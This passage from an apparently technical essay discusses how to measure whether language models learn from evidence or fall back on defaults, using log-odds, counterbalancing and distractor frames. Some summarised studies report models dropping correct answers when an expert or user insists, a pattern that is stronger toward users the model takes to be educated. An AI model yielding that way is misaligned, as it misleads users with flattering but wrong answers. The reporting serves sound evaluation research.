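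They also asked whether the reversals made the answers better or worse. Suppose a model gets a fraction *a* of its first answers right, then abandons right answers at rate *h* and corrects wrong ones at rate *b*. Its accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × b − a × h

which is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts at 90% must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. None of the five models in the main test managed this under expert disagreement, and their accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Claude Opus 4.8, which hardly reversed at all, was the only one of the newer four that didn't lose accuracy.

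The supposed expert always contradicted the model, so it was right only when the model had been wrong, which was 10% to 17% of the time in the main test. A real specialist would be right much more often, so these losses are weak evidence about whether it is wise to listen to specialists.

### Human experts against algorithms

A model's stated trust in experts is a poor guide to its behaviour. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) measured both in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In mid-2024 they asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a film. All eight rated the human experts higher on average, by between 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 31 points (Llama 3 70B).

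The same models then received a prompt for six of the tasks that listed ten predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes. One of the two predictors was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the better one in half of the trials. The model had to bet $100 on one of them for the next prediction.

This time the models favoured the algorithm. When the tasks were predicting student performance and reoffending, they bet on it about 70% of the time, though always betting on the better predictor would have meant choosing it 50% of the time. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the models spotted the better predictor significantly more often when it was the algorithm, and in three the opposite was true. When Bo and colleagues ran two of the tasks with a pair of algorithms instead, the models had no consistent favourite, so the tendency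 probably came from the words "human" and "algorithm" rather than another feature of the prompt.

The models' trust ratings favoured the human, but their bets leaned towards the algorithm when the examples left room for doubt. This suggests that the ratings didn't measure the prior behind the bets, so it is risky to estimate a prior with one kind of question and subtract it from the answers to another. A no-evidence run should use the same betting or recommendation question that the model will answer after seeing the evidence. Bo and colleagues included examples with every bet, so it's unclear whether the models would have preferred the algorithm before seeing any.

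When the team repeated both tests in January 2026 on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each of the three families, the average gap in stated trust had almost disappeared, and all six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict. Their bets had also improved a great deal. According to the team's regressions, a smaller model shown a better human expert picked the human about 31% of the time in 2024 and about 93% in 2026. A slight preference for the algorithm may remain (p = 0.06). An expertise prior measured on one generation of models can evidently vanish or change sign in the next, so anyone relying on one should measure it again on the model they are testing.

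### Users who seem to be experts

Models also represent the apparent expertise of the person asking. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for this representation in three small open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They recorded the models' internal activity on sentences in which a user claims long experience and on sentences in which a user claims to be a beginner. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents expertise, and any new prompt can be scored by how far the model's activity lies along it.

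The score rose when someone who asked a work-related question mentioned the relevant profession instead of an unrelated one. To check that the direction affected the models' behaviour, Fuentes and Mueller pushed the models' activity along it. Pushing towards expertise made the answers harder to read by two standard readability formulas, and pushing away made them easier. In another task, the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job, and pushing away from expertise cut Llama 3 8B's hiring rate from 95% to 41%.

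Users don't have to state their profession to change how a model responds. Education and income affected the models too, and income affected both the internal score and the reading level of the answers. The engineering terms in a client's record could therefore make the model treat the client as an engineer. However, these experiments don't show that an expert user makes a model choose the specialist's frame, because an answer can be more technical without changing the recommendation.

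An informal test on Llama 2 13B Chat (2023) found that the user's apparent education changes the answer itself. After the model had correctly solved a grade-school maths problem, the user insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason. Across 1,000 problems, the model adopted the wrong answer 62% of the time. Steering its internal activity towards "educated user" raised this to 97%, and steering it towards "uneducated user" lowered it to 39%. Steering in a random direction, as a control, made no difference. When the user was right and the model was wrong, the model also accepted corrections more readily from a user it represented as educated. The effect is large, but Llama 2 was already easy to talk out of correct answers, and the test provides no evidence about current models.

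Another informal project tested whether models abandon a false description of their user. For example, the prompt would say that the user was a child, and the user would then mention a pension provider. In a word-guessing game, the models hardly ever adapted. A follow-up used language models to write more realistic scenarios, play the user and grade the replies. The scenarios were supposed to contain only indirect signs of who the user was, but the models that wrote them kept making the user ask outright for simpler or more advanced answers, and the judges gave these scenarios high marks. This was a flaw because a model can give the answers a user asks for without changing its view of the user.

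With only 16 scenarios, each run once per setup, the scores are weak evidence, and the transcripts are more interesting. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes noted in its reasoning that the "child" was clearly an adult, but still answered as if to a child because the prompt told it to. A description in the prompt is partly an instruction, so a model can notice evidence against the description and still follow it.

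### Judging a case as a specialist would

None of this shows that a model takes the specialist's view by default, and no published experiment seems to measure that directly. A suitable experiment would give a model cases in which two frames lead to different choices, with no expert, no assigned role and no evidence about the client, and count how often the model follows the frame that specialists put first. Real specialists would need to identify that frame, since the experimenter might guess wrong.

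The nearest evidence is mixed and comes from *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which tests how well models predict clauses that researchers have hidden from contracts. When the hidden clause reversed a legal or market default, accuracy was only about 60%. For one familiar type of agreement, the models were just as accurate when they saw none of the contract's language, which is effectively a test without evidence. Lawyers made a similar mistake on another contract, where many of those who answered wrongly chose a sensible, common arrangement that the contract did not contain. The models' guesses therefore resemble those of professionals, but a model trained on thousands of contracts would favour the usual clause whether or not it reasoned like a lawyer.

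Two other comparisons suggest that models don't judge as specialists do. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) gave eight models contract questions that earlier researchers had put to both lay people and legal professionals. Most of the models' answers were closer to the lay people's, but the models had been assigned personas and may answer differently by default. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), psychologists and biomedical researchers rated scientific conclusions as less credible than lay people did, while ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them as much more credible than lay people did. A model can evidently trust experts without thinking like one. Scientists know how often conclusions fail to hold up, and a model that simply trusted scientists would not take this into account.

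A default frame may also have nothing to do with expertise. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that, across seven models, 74.5% of responses to English input assumed American institutions, whereas a lawyer would first ask which country the user was in.

Experimenters can also give a model a specialist's default by accident. Tang and Lin's system prompt, the instruction that starts each conversation, told every model that it was "an expert professional assistant". This does no harm in their design, because every condition included it. In the bridge experiment, the same phrase could push the model towards safety before it read anything about the client. Only a run without the evidence or the phrase would show whether the model already favours safety.

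### When deferring to experts is rational

Deferring to experts is often right, and Bayes' rule can require it. When nine experts wrongly contradicted Llama 3.3 70B on BoolQ, its log-odds moved 7.97 towards their answer, equivalent to a Bayes factor of about 2,900. Nine independent experts who are each right only 71% of the time would justify that shift. For nine language models the shift was 3.70, which corresponds to independent sources that are each right about 60% of the time. Neither accuracy is unreasonable, but real experts share training and make some of the same mistakes, so nine who agree provide weaker evidence than nine independent ones.

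Tang and Lin accept that a Bayesian reasoner can rationally change its view in response to an expert label, and that the size of the change should depend on how reliable such sources are. The models also respond to statements about reliability. Adding that the expert might be wrong cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversals from 7.8% to 1.4%. Rational deference explains Llama 2's behaviour less well, because it gave up correct arithmetic that it could have checked, even though the user offered no argument.

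Even a prior that is justified because it matches bridge owners in general is still a confound. Suppose, as another invented figure, that 80% of bridge owners care most about safety. A model that always recommends the stronger plan would be right about four clients in five, and this would be a sensible default without other information. But it would also recommend the stronger plan to a client whose record showed that they cared more about something else. The model has learned from a client's record only if a different record would have led to a different recommendation.

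Mentioning an expert in the evidence confounds the experiment in the same way as engineering vocabulary. If the experimenter presents the client's record in a note from "a structural engineer", the title alone could raise the model's safety share, and the regression from the previous section would attribute the rise to the record. Presenting the same record without the title would show how much the title adds.

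The case for deferring to experts is also weaker for preferences than for facts. An engineer knows better than most people whether a repair will last, but has no special knowledge of whether a particular client would accept lane closures to get it. Neither Bajaj and Tiganj nor Tang and Lin asked what a particular person wanted. A model might also treat an engineer as an authority on the client's preferences, which would be much harder to justify, but nobody seems to have tested this.

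## Balanced frames

An experimenter who shows the bridge model only evidence for safety cannot separate what it learned from what it already favoured. Balanced frames can fix this, but the term could refer to either of two designs, which control for different things.

For an even start, the experimenter chooses two frames that the model uses equally often when it has no evidence. Safety and traffic don't qualify, because the model judges by safety 80% of the time, but it might use traffic and noise for the neighbours equally often. If the experimenter then shows it the record of a client who cares most about noise, a model that ignores the record will have a target share of 50%.

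Counterbalancing keeps safety and traffic but makes each the target in half the runs. A model that ignores the records then averages a 50% target share, whatever its default, because any default that raises the share in one half of the runs lowers it by the same amount in the other.

An even start removes the default that appears in the no-evidence run, but not a lean caused by the vocabulary of the evidence. Suppose a record that mentions residents and night work moves the evenly split model from 50% noise to 65%, whatever the client chose. If noise is the only target, this looks like 15 points of learning. Counterbalancing makes each kind of record the placebo for the other, and the experimenter would find no difference because noise is at 65% after both.

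A near-even baseline can be misleading, as a small pilot with GPT-5.2 shows. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked the model, with its reasoning switched off, whether to first treat disaster patients who came by private ambulance or those who came on foot from a bus terminal. It chose the patients on foot 47% of the time. This rose to 81% when the prompt added that the chief of emergency medicine preferred to treat them first, and to 88% when the chief instead preferred the ambulance patients. Taken alone, the first increase would look like deference to an expert.

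The main study tested models from five families on choices such as saving five young people or six old ones. Each model chose without a cue, with a cue towards one group, and with the same cue towards the other group. Where a model's choices were evenly split without a cue, the two cues had significantly unequal effects in 44% of cases, and in 39% on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Correcting for the number of tests lowers these figures to 43% and 29%. On a third set, of everyday dilemmas, the figure was 9%. In one extreme case, Grok 4.1 Fast chose evenly between men and women without a cue. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it save the women 99% of the time.

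Most of the cues were forms of social pressure, such as "It would make me really happy if you favored" one group, so following them isn't revision. The cue most like a client's record was a set of three example choices that favoured one group. Switching reasoning on more than tripled the effect of these examples, and the models often treated the examples in their reasoning as evidence of a hidden rule. But DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 moved towards saving the rich whether the examples favoured the rich or the poor. If the experiment had used only examples that favoured the rich, this shift would have looked like learning.

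### The two-direction contrast

In the bridge example, the model judges by safety 90% of the time after a record that supports safety and 65% of the time after one that supports traffic. The two-direction contrast is the difference between these shares, 25 points. Both shares measure the same frame, so a model that ignored the evidence would have a contrast of zero. The average target share gives the same information, since it equals 50% plus half the contrast, here 62.5%.

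The contrast also solves the problem of one equation with two unknowns from the regression. If L is the log-likelihood ratio of each record (0.81), the two halves of the experiment give:

log-odds of safety after a safety record = a × prior log-odds + b × L

log-odds of safety after a traffic record = a × prior log-odds − b × L

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the default and leaves 2 × b × L. Averaging the two lines removes the evidence and leaves a × prior log-odds. For the bridge model, the left sides are 2.20 and 0.62. Their difference is 1.58 and their average is 1.41, which makes b about 0.97 and a about 1, both close to the ideal.

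The three models that were indistinguishable with evidence for safety alone now look completely different:

| a | b | Safety share after safety record | Safety share after traffic record | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 64% | 26 points |
| 1.58 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| 0 | 2.71 | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

Estimating b this way doesn't require a no-evidence run, which can itself be unreliable. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, found this with language models acting as agents that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They chose 160 tasks, mostly in customer service, where at some point the agent could usefully look up either of two things first, such as a hotel's ratings or its prices. They wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which lookup came first, and also ran the agent without a plan.

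On the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna ran lookup A first 90.9% of the time with the A-first plan, 84.9% without a plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. The rates under the two plans differed by 90.6 points. The A-first plan raised the rate by only 6 points over no plan, so that comparison alone could suggest that plans have little effect on the model. Across both models and all three groups of tasks, the A-first plan added 6 to 24 points over no plan, while the two plans differed by 67 to 99 points.

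The contrast is the sum of the step from the A-first plan to no plan (5.99 points) and the step from no plan to the B-first plan (84.64 points). A model that already chooses A most of the time has little room to choose it more often. On the airline tasks, Luna chose A 89.3% of the time without a plan, so the A-first plan could add at most 10.7 points, and it added 9.8.

Li, Ning and Kong then tested where the default came from. In 40 retail and airline tasks, A was the first order or reservation in the customer's account and B was the last. When they reversed the list and changed nothing else, the share of no-plan runs that chose A fell by 63 to 98 points across three models. Luna's share on the retail tasks fell from 96.7% to zero, so its default was largely to start at the top of the list. The apparent effect of the A-first plan rose from 3.3 to 100 points, while that of the B-first plan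 fell from 100 to zero. The contrast between the plans was at least 96.7 points for every model in both list orders.

The bridge model's 80% could have a similar cause if the stronger plan always comes first in the prompt. Varying the order of the plans would test this. The agents that showed a contrast near 100 points were following an instruction and didn't have to infer anything, so a contrast that large is unlikely with real evidence. A single sentence naming the priority had nearly as large an effect, between 87 and 100 points on the retail and airline tasks.

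### Percentage points or log-odds

The bridge model's 25-point contrast consists of a 10-point move towards safety and a 15-point move towards traffic. In percentage points, the model seems to learn more readily that a client cares about traffic, but in log-odds the two moves are almost equal (0.81 and 0.77).

The scales give different results because evidence multiplies the odds. An ideal observer who starts at four to one for safety (80%) might move to nine to one (90%) after evidence for safety, or to about 1.8 to one (64%) after equally strong evidence against it. The first move is 10 percentage points and the second is 16, so anyone who expects equal moves in points will wrongly conclude that the observer is biased.

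The default also affects the size of the contrast when the experimenter measures it in points. This is what an ideal observer would do with the same two records from three different starting points:

| Safety share at the start | After safety record | After traffic record | Contrast in points | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 31% | 38 | 1.62 |
| 80% | 90% | 64% | 26 | 1.62 |
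| 97% | 98.6% | 93.5% | 5 | 1.62 |

Counterbalancing keeps the default from being mistaken for learning on either scale, but only log-odds show that these three observers learned equally well. Percentage points are better for measuring how many clients would get a different recommendation. Starting the model at 50% complements counterbalancing, because opposite updates of equal strength are then the same size on both scales.

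Asymmetries can remain even in log-odds. Some BBQ questions describe an ambiguous situation and ask which of two people, one with a high income and one with a low one, fits an unflattering description. The models that Blandfort and colleagues tested chose the low-income person 68% of the time without a cue, 71% with cues towards that person and 49% with cues towards the other. The contrast between the two cues is 22 points, close to the bridge model's 25, but nearly all of it comes from cues against the stereotype. In log-odds, the averages moved by 0.79 against the stereotype and only 0.14 towards it. The contrast alone doesn't show this difference, so a no-evidence run is still worth doing.

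### Biases that follow the target

Counterbalancing cancels a model's lean only if the lean is toward the same frame in both halves of the experiment. Suppose the experimenter asks "Does this client care most about safety?" after the safety records and "Does this client care most about traffic?" after the traffic records. The correct answer is yes both times, so a model that tends to say yes will do well in both halves without using the records. Always listing the target plan first would create the same problem for a model that tends to pick the first option.

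Asking the same question in both halves would help, but a model could favor "yes" for several reasons. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated three of them: the word itself, its position in the list of options, and the verdict, meaning whether the model affirms or rejects what the question proposes. The study tested ten models, in 23 configurations, on twenty moral dilemmas over 1.35 million trials.

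The basic comparison uses two separate conversations, one asking whether the model approves of a course of action and the other asking whether it opposes that action. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours the action when "yes" means favouring it, and p₋ the probability that it favours the action when "no" means favouring it. Then p₊ − p₋ measures the pull towards "yes", and p₊ + p₋ − 1 measures the model's stance on the action. The arithmetic is the same as in the bridge example, where subtracting removed the default and adding removed the evidence.

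Repeating both questions with "no" printed before "yes" separates the word from its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, had a total pull of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it leaned very strongly towards "no". Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position at the end. (Only 43% of the planned sets of four answers were complete for this model, so these figures are less certain than most.)

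This still doesn't separate the word from the verdict, because "yes" always affirms. A pull away from the word "yes" could therefore cancel out a pull towards affirming. Huang replaced the words with labels, such as A for yes and B for no, and varied the question, the labels and their order independently. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no pull in the yes/no test (−0.08, not clearly different from zero), but with the labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming, the largest of any configuration.

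In the bridge experiment with matched questions, an otherwise indifferent model with a pull of 0.42 would affirm 71% of the time and reject 29%. Its target share would then be 71% in both halves, even if it had learned nothing. To cancel this effect, the experimenter would have to ask both questions after each kind of record.

Another solution is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model classify the answer. When Huang tried this, two judge models gave the same clear classification to 97.5% of the answers and never assigned opposite choices to the same answer. Free-form answers remove biases towards words and positions in the list of answers, but the wording of the records and the order of the plans still need balancing.

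### Balance in each case

A model can be balanced on average without being balanced on any single case. Suppose the bridge model judges old bridges by safety 97% of the time and busy ones by safety 3% of the time. With equal numbers of each, it judges by safety 50% of the time overall. An ideal observer with these defaults would have a contrast of only 5 points, compared with 38 if every bridge started at 50%.

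Converting the averages to log-odds makes this worse. The average safety share would be 52.6% after safety records and 47.4% after traffic records. That is a contrast of 0.21 in log-odds, about an eighth of the correct 1.62. The experimenter should therefore calculate log-odds for each bridge before averaging.

How the experimenter assigns the records matters even more. If all the old bridges come with safety records and all the busy ones with traffic records, each frame is the target half the time, but the model will have a target share of 97% without reading any of the records. Counterbalancing works reliably only if the same bridge appears with both kinds of record, in separate conversations. Random assignment is a weaker alternative that needs many bridges to balance the defaults on average.

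### Other models and wordings

A starting point that is even for one model may be uneven for another, or for the same model with a different prompt. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) measured how much difference a single sentence can make in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*. Seven models played two four-player games. In one, each player takes up to 30 tokens from a shared resource. In the other, each player contributes up to 30 tokens to a project that fails if the total is below 60.

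The prompt presented a number as already filled in, followed by one of four sentences. The table gives the average increase in the probability of choosing that number, in percentage points, compared with a prompt without a pre-filled number:

| Wording | Extraction game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: pre-selected, but open to change | 53 | 41 |
| Explicit: keep it or choose another | 70 | 43 |
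| Permission: select whatever number you prefer | 42 | 15 |
| Instruction: the system suggests this number | 70 | 32 |

In both games, the pre-filled number had the smallest effect under the permission wording. The instruction wording raised the effect above the neutral level only in the extraction game, although the paper's introduction claims an increase in both. These averages hide large differences between models. With 18 pre-filled in the extraction game, Llama 3.3 70B chose it 99% of the time under the neutral wording and never under the permission wording, while GPT-5.1 chose a pre-filled 26 at least 92% of the time under all four wordings. Under the neutral wording, the effect on GPT-5.4 was 63 points in the extraction game and 4 in the other game, while the effect on Llama was 35 points in the extraction game and 96 in the other.

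A sentence introducing a client's record could influence answers much as a pre-filled number does, even though the number isn't evidence about anyone's preferences. If the safety records begin with "The client's file suggests" and the traffic records with "Decide as you prefer", the contrast between the two sets will partly measure the difference in wording. Both sets need the same introduction, and repeating the experiment with a different one would show whether the contrast depends on the wording.

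Montero-Porras and colleagues also compared pre-filling a model's favourite number with pre-filling other numbers. In the extraction game, under the neutral wording, pre-filling raised a number's probability by 25 percentage points if it was already the favourite and by 58 if it wasn't. Models might follow suggestions more when they disagree with them, but a favourite also has less room to rise because its probability starts higher. A comparison in percentage points can't separate these two explanations.

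Luna's strong tendency to affirm also depended on the wording of the questions. It appeared with every set of labels and at every level of reasoning that Huang tested. But when full questions about opposite actions replaced the approve/oppose pair, it fell from 0.42 to between 0.07 and 0.13, not clearly different from zero. Using the original 0.42 to correct Luna's answers to the other questions would have introduced a new bias.

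### Unequal evidence

The bridge calculation assumes that the two kinds of record are equally strong evidence, which is true in the example because each type of client picks their preferred plan 60% of the time. Suppose that clients who care about safety pick the stronger plan 80% of the time, while clients who care about traffic still pick it 40%. Two choices of the stronger plan then have a Bayes factor of (0.8/0.4)² = 4 in favour of safety. Two choices of the less disruptive plan have a Bayes factor of (0.6/0.2)² = 9 in favour of traffic.

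With these records, an ideal observer who starts at 80% safety moves to 94% or 31%. The moves are unequal even in log-odds (1.39 and 2.20), though the observer has no bias. The default still cancels out of the contrast, so the experimenter can estimate b by dividing the contrast by the sum of the two log-likelihood ratios. But half the sum of the two results no longer measures the default alone. An experimenter who used it to estimate a would get 0.71 and wrongly conclude that the observer gave the prior too little weight.

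Matching the wording doesn't guarantee that two pieces of evidence are equally strong. When Blandfort and colleagues told Grok 4.1 Fast about a survey on whether to save the poor or the rich, it followed the survey only if the result favoured the poor. This could be a bias against the rich, or Grok could have found a survey favouring the rich harder to believe, in which case giving it less weight would be reasonable.

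### Ceilings and missing answers

A model with a strong stance can show a contrast near zero even if it is sensitive to what the experimenter varied. Huang models the probability of favouring an action as a logistic function of (θ ± m)/s, where θ is the model's stance, measured separately with ratings, m is the pull of the answer format, and s is how gradually the choice changes with the stance. If m and s are both 0.2 (invented values), the probabilities for the two versions of the question differ by 46 percentage points when the stance is neutral (θ = 0) but by only 4 when it is strong (θ = 0.8).

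Two models had yes/no contrasts near zero but were otherwise quite different. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to neutral on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so a real pull would have been visible. Gemini 3 Flash was close to neutral on only three, and the fit suggested that it had larger pulls towards "no" and towards the first option, which worked against each other. A near-zero contrast could also mask real pulls in the bridge experiment if the model has firm opinions about most of the bridges.

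Log-odds can't fully correct for a ceiling effect. To avoid infinite values, Blandfort and colleagues add half a choice to each count before calculating the odds. A model that picks safety in all of 100 trials gets log-odds of 5.3, and one that picks it in all of 1,000 trials gets 7.6, so at the extremes the estimate depends on the number of trials as much as on the model. Blandfort and colleagues left dishonesty out of the values in their everyday dilemmas because most models never chose it.

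Refusals can also unbalance an experiment that is otherwise balanced. Qwen3 235B with reasoning failed to give a valid answer in 15% of trials when the examples favoured the poor and in 61% when they favoured the rich. A contrast based on the remaining answers compares 85% of the first group with 39% of the second, and the model may have refused the cases in which it disagreed with the examples. Papers should therefore report the refusal rate for each half next to the contrast.

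## Distractor frames

With only two frames, a model that stops choosing by safety has to choose by traffic. Suppose a confusing record makes the bridge model answer at random. Its traffic share rises from 20% to 50%, although it has learned nothing about the client. Counterbalancing would detect this, because the traffic share would also be 50% after a safety record, but it would miss a model that learns only what a client doesn't care about. Such a model might conclude from a record of less disruptive plans that safety matters little to this client, then choose by traffic because there is no other frame.

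A distractor frame is an available frame that is neither the default nor the target. In the bridge example, the experimenter could add two distractors, the bridge's appearance and the noise for the neighbours. A model that has learned only that safety matters less should then spread its choices over traffic, appearance and noise, while a model that has learned that the client cares about traffic should choose based on traffic.

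Distractors also make a model less likely to score well by guessing. A model that guesses between two answers gets at least eight out of ten right about 5.5% of the time, compared with 0.04% for four answers. But researchers have to be able to tell from the model's choice which frame it used, so four frames need four repair plans: the strongest, the one that keeps the most lanes open, the best-looking and the quietest.

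### The specific shift

In another invented example, the model without evidence judges by safety 70% of the time and by traffic, appearance and noise 10% of the time each. The experimenter then shows it the record of a client who cares most about traffic. Here are three possible results:

| | Safety | Traffic | Appearance | Noise | Specific shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | |
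| General drift | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Only traffic rises | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 30 points |
| Ideal observer | 46.7% | 40% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 33 points |

The last column shows how much more the target gained than the average distractor:

specific shift = change in target share − mean change in distractor shares

In the general-drift case, the target frame's share doubles, and an experimenter who reported only that share would claim a success. But the shares for appearance and noise also double, so the specific shift, which is the target's rise minus the distractors' rise, is 10 − 10 = 0. When only traffic's share rises, the specific shift is 30 − 0 = 30.

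The mean has to exclude the default. Since the shares add up to 100%, including it would always make the score four thirds of the target's change, regardless of how the distractors changed. The score for the general drift would then be 13 points.

The ideal observer in the last row has seen a record that is six times as probable from a client who cares about traffic as from a client with any of the other priorities. Its share for traffic therefore rises and its shares for all three other frames fall, so a correct update slightly lowers the distractors' shares.

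The formula works best when the target and the distractors start at similar shares. Suppose traffic starts at 15% and the two distractors at 7.5% each, and all three double when safety falls to 40%. The specific shift is 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 points, even though traffic was twice as common as each distractor both before and after. The logarithm of the ratio of the target's share to a distractor's avoids this problem because it doesn't change here. For the ideal observer in the table, it rises by 1.79, the logarithm of the Bayes factor of six.

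### Six beliefs and their mixtures

Wu and colleagues trained models on reactions to everyday events and tested them with a questionnaire that has built-in distractors. It describes 96 situations and offers six replies to each, written as if by someone who feels worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. Random choice would select each belief 16.7% of the time. After training on one belief, the ten models chose the matching reply on 31% to 41% of the items about topics the training hadn't covered, averaged over the six beliefs.

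The most useful distractors for a negative belief are the other two negative beliefs, because a model that had only become gloomier would also choose "worthless" more often. When the models chose a belief with the right sign (negative or positive), they chose the trained one 46% to 52% of the time. A general change of mood would give 33%, so the models picked up the particular belief as well as the mood.

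Making each belief the target in turn extends counterbalancing to six options, so the push towards "worthy" from neutral training averages out to zero.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues diluted the evidence. For each negative belief, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on sets in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the replies (the evidence share) came from the target belief. The remaining replies were either neutral or came from the other two negative beliefs. The team then calculated the specific shift, which they call "specificity", by subtracting the mean shift towards the other two beliefs from the shift towards the target.

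With neutral filler, specificity tended to rise with the evidence share (rank correlation 0.51). With competing filler, it was 6.2 points lower on average across 36 matched pairs of models. Competing replies are evidence for the distractors, so they should raise the shift that the formula subtracts. Specificity would then fall even if the target gained as much as before, so the lower average doesn't prove that these replies interfered with learning the target. If the two distractors split the filler evenly at an evidence share of 20%, each would have twice as many replies as the target. A model that learned correctly should then have negative specificity. Reporting the target's shift and the distractors' shift separately would show how much of the difference came from each.

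The team also presented the same training sentences in four ways. They call these "frames", though only the wording and layout around the sentences differ. The table gives the shift towards the trained belief in percentage points:

| Presentation | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reply | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thought | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
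| Entry in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Example on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Presenting identical sentences as a worksheet roughly halved their effect. Poor learning does not explain the drop, since Qwen3 8B learned the worksheet version best, judging by its predictions on held-out text, but shifted least with it. An experimenter who presents the evidence for the target as a client's own words and the evidence for a distractor as a table could therefore find a shift specific to the target that comes from the layout.

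### When the evidence fits two frames equally well

A distractor can also be a rival explanation of the evidence. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses such explanations to test models. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 of a user's choices between two AI tools. The user always chooses the tool that combines a particular value with a particular surface feature. For example, the user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and never changes its behaviour.

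The test question then swaps the features. The model has to predict whether this user would pick a harm-avoiding tool that never changes, which follows the value, or an error-correcting tool that adapts, which follows the surface feature.

Nine models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B, followed the value in 30% of about 105,000 trials. Every model's rate was significantly below 50%. In three of five same-family pairs, the larger model followed the value less often than the smaller one.

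The models couldn't have learned what users care about from the examples alone, because a user who cares about avoiding harm and a user who likes adaptive tools would have made exactly the same choices. The Bayes factor between the two explanations is therefore one, and an ideal observer would answer from its prior about whether people choose tools for their values or their features. More examples of the same kind shouldn't change that answer, and the models followed the value 31% of the time with the fewest examples and 30% with the most. The 30% therefore measures a default. Ashkinaze and colleagues also suggest that the results can be viewed as a test of the "inductive biases" that models bring from training.

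The default doesn't seem to come from a liking for particular features. Crowdworkers rated the candidate features, and the team favoured those for which neither value seemed better than the other. Each value was also the preferred one in some trials and the rejected one in others. Adjusting for each model's tendency to favour some values over others changed the result by only 0.003 on average.

A follow-up does point to a real failure, because the models went by the underlying value only 33% of the time even when the prompt removed the ambiguity by telling them to. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure to 25%, and the models' reasoning often mentioned the surface features. They did well on other questions that named the values, so the hard part was probably working out which value the choices expressed. It's unclear how people would do, because the human studies only checked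 the materials and didn't include the test. The models are also more than a year old.

The bridge experiment could have the same flaw by accident. If the plans that kept lanes open were also the quietest, the client's record would support noise as much as traffic. An ideal observer who starts with the four shares above and sees a Bayes factor of six for both traffic and noise would end at 35% safety, 30% traffic, 30% noise and 5% appearance. The specific shift would be 12.5 points instead of 33, even though the observer updated correctly. The record needs some choices in which the less disruptive plan was the noisier one, for instance because the crew worked at night.

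### Distractors that are too weak or too close

A distractor frame is of little use if no one would choose it. Suppose the two distractors are the length of a plan's title and the colour of the contractor's vans, and the model starts at 70% safety, 28% traffic and 1% for each distractor. If it then becomes unsure between safety and traffic and puts 49% on each, the specific shift is 21 points, even though the model learned nothing about traffic in particular. The chance of a lucky guess is also back to almost one in two.

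A no-evidence run shows whether the model ever uses a distractor. A more demanding check makes each distractor the target in turn. For example, if showing the model the record of a client who always chose the best-looking bridge doesn't raise the appearance share, a flat appearance share in the main experiment means very little.

One of the six beliefs had the opposite problem. Training models to feel unlovable raised their choice of "unlovable" by 9.5 points and their choice of "worthless" by 13.7. Someone who feels unlovable may well feel worthless too, so this spillover could be a reasonable inference, but the formula penalizes it. The questionnaire's wording may also have contributed. Nine clinicians sorted its replies by belief without seeing the key, and among the negative beliefs they confused these two most often. Asking people to sort the options before the experiment is an easy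 way to find such pairs.

### Added options change the original choice

Adding the frames appearance and noise to the bridge experiment would be harmless if it did not change the odds between safety and traffic. Choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. If it held, a model that preferred safety to traffic by four to one would still do so after the two frames were added.

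Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested independence of irrelevant alternatives on Jev, an online model that returns a probability for every option on a list. Jev labelled bank customers' queries, other requests and news stories. For each text, the researchers took the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model.

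Every kind of added label changed the log-odds between the original two. In the customer queries and other requests, the typical systematic change was between 0.20 and 0.52. For comparison, the bridge client's two past choices changed them by 0.81. Even a news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability changed the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, slightly more than the variation between repeated calls (0.15 to 0.17). The changes from such far-fetched labels went in different directions and nearly cancelled out on average, so they affect single cases more than totals.

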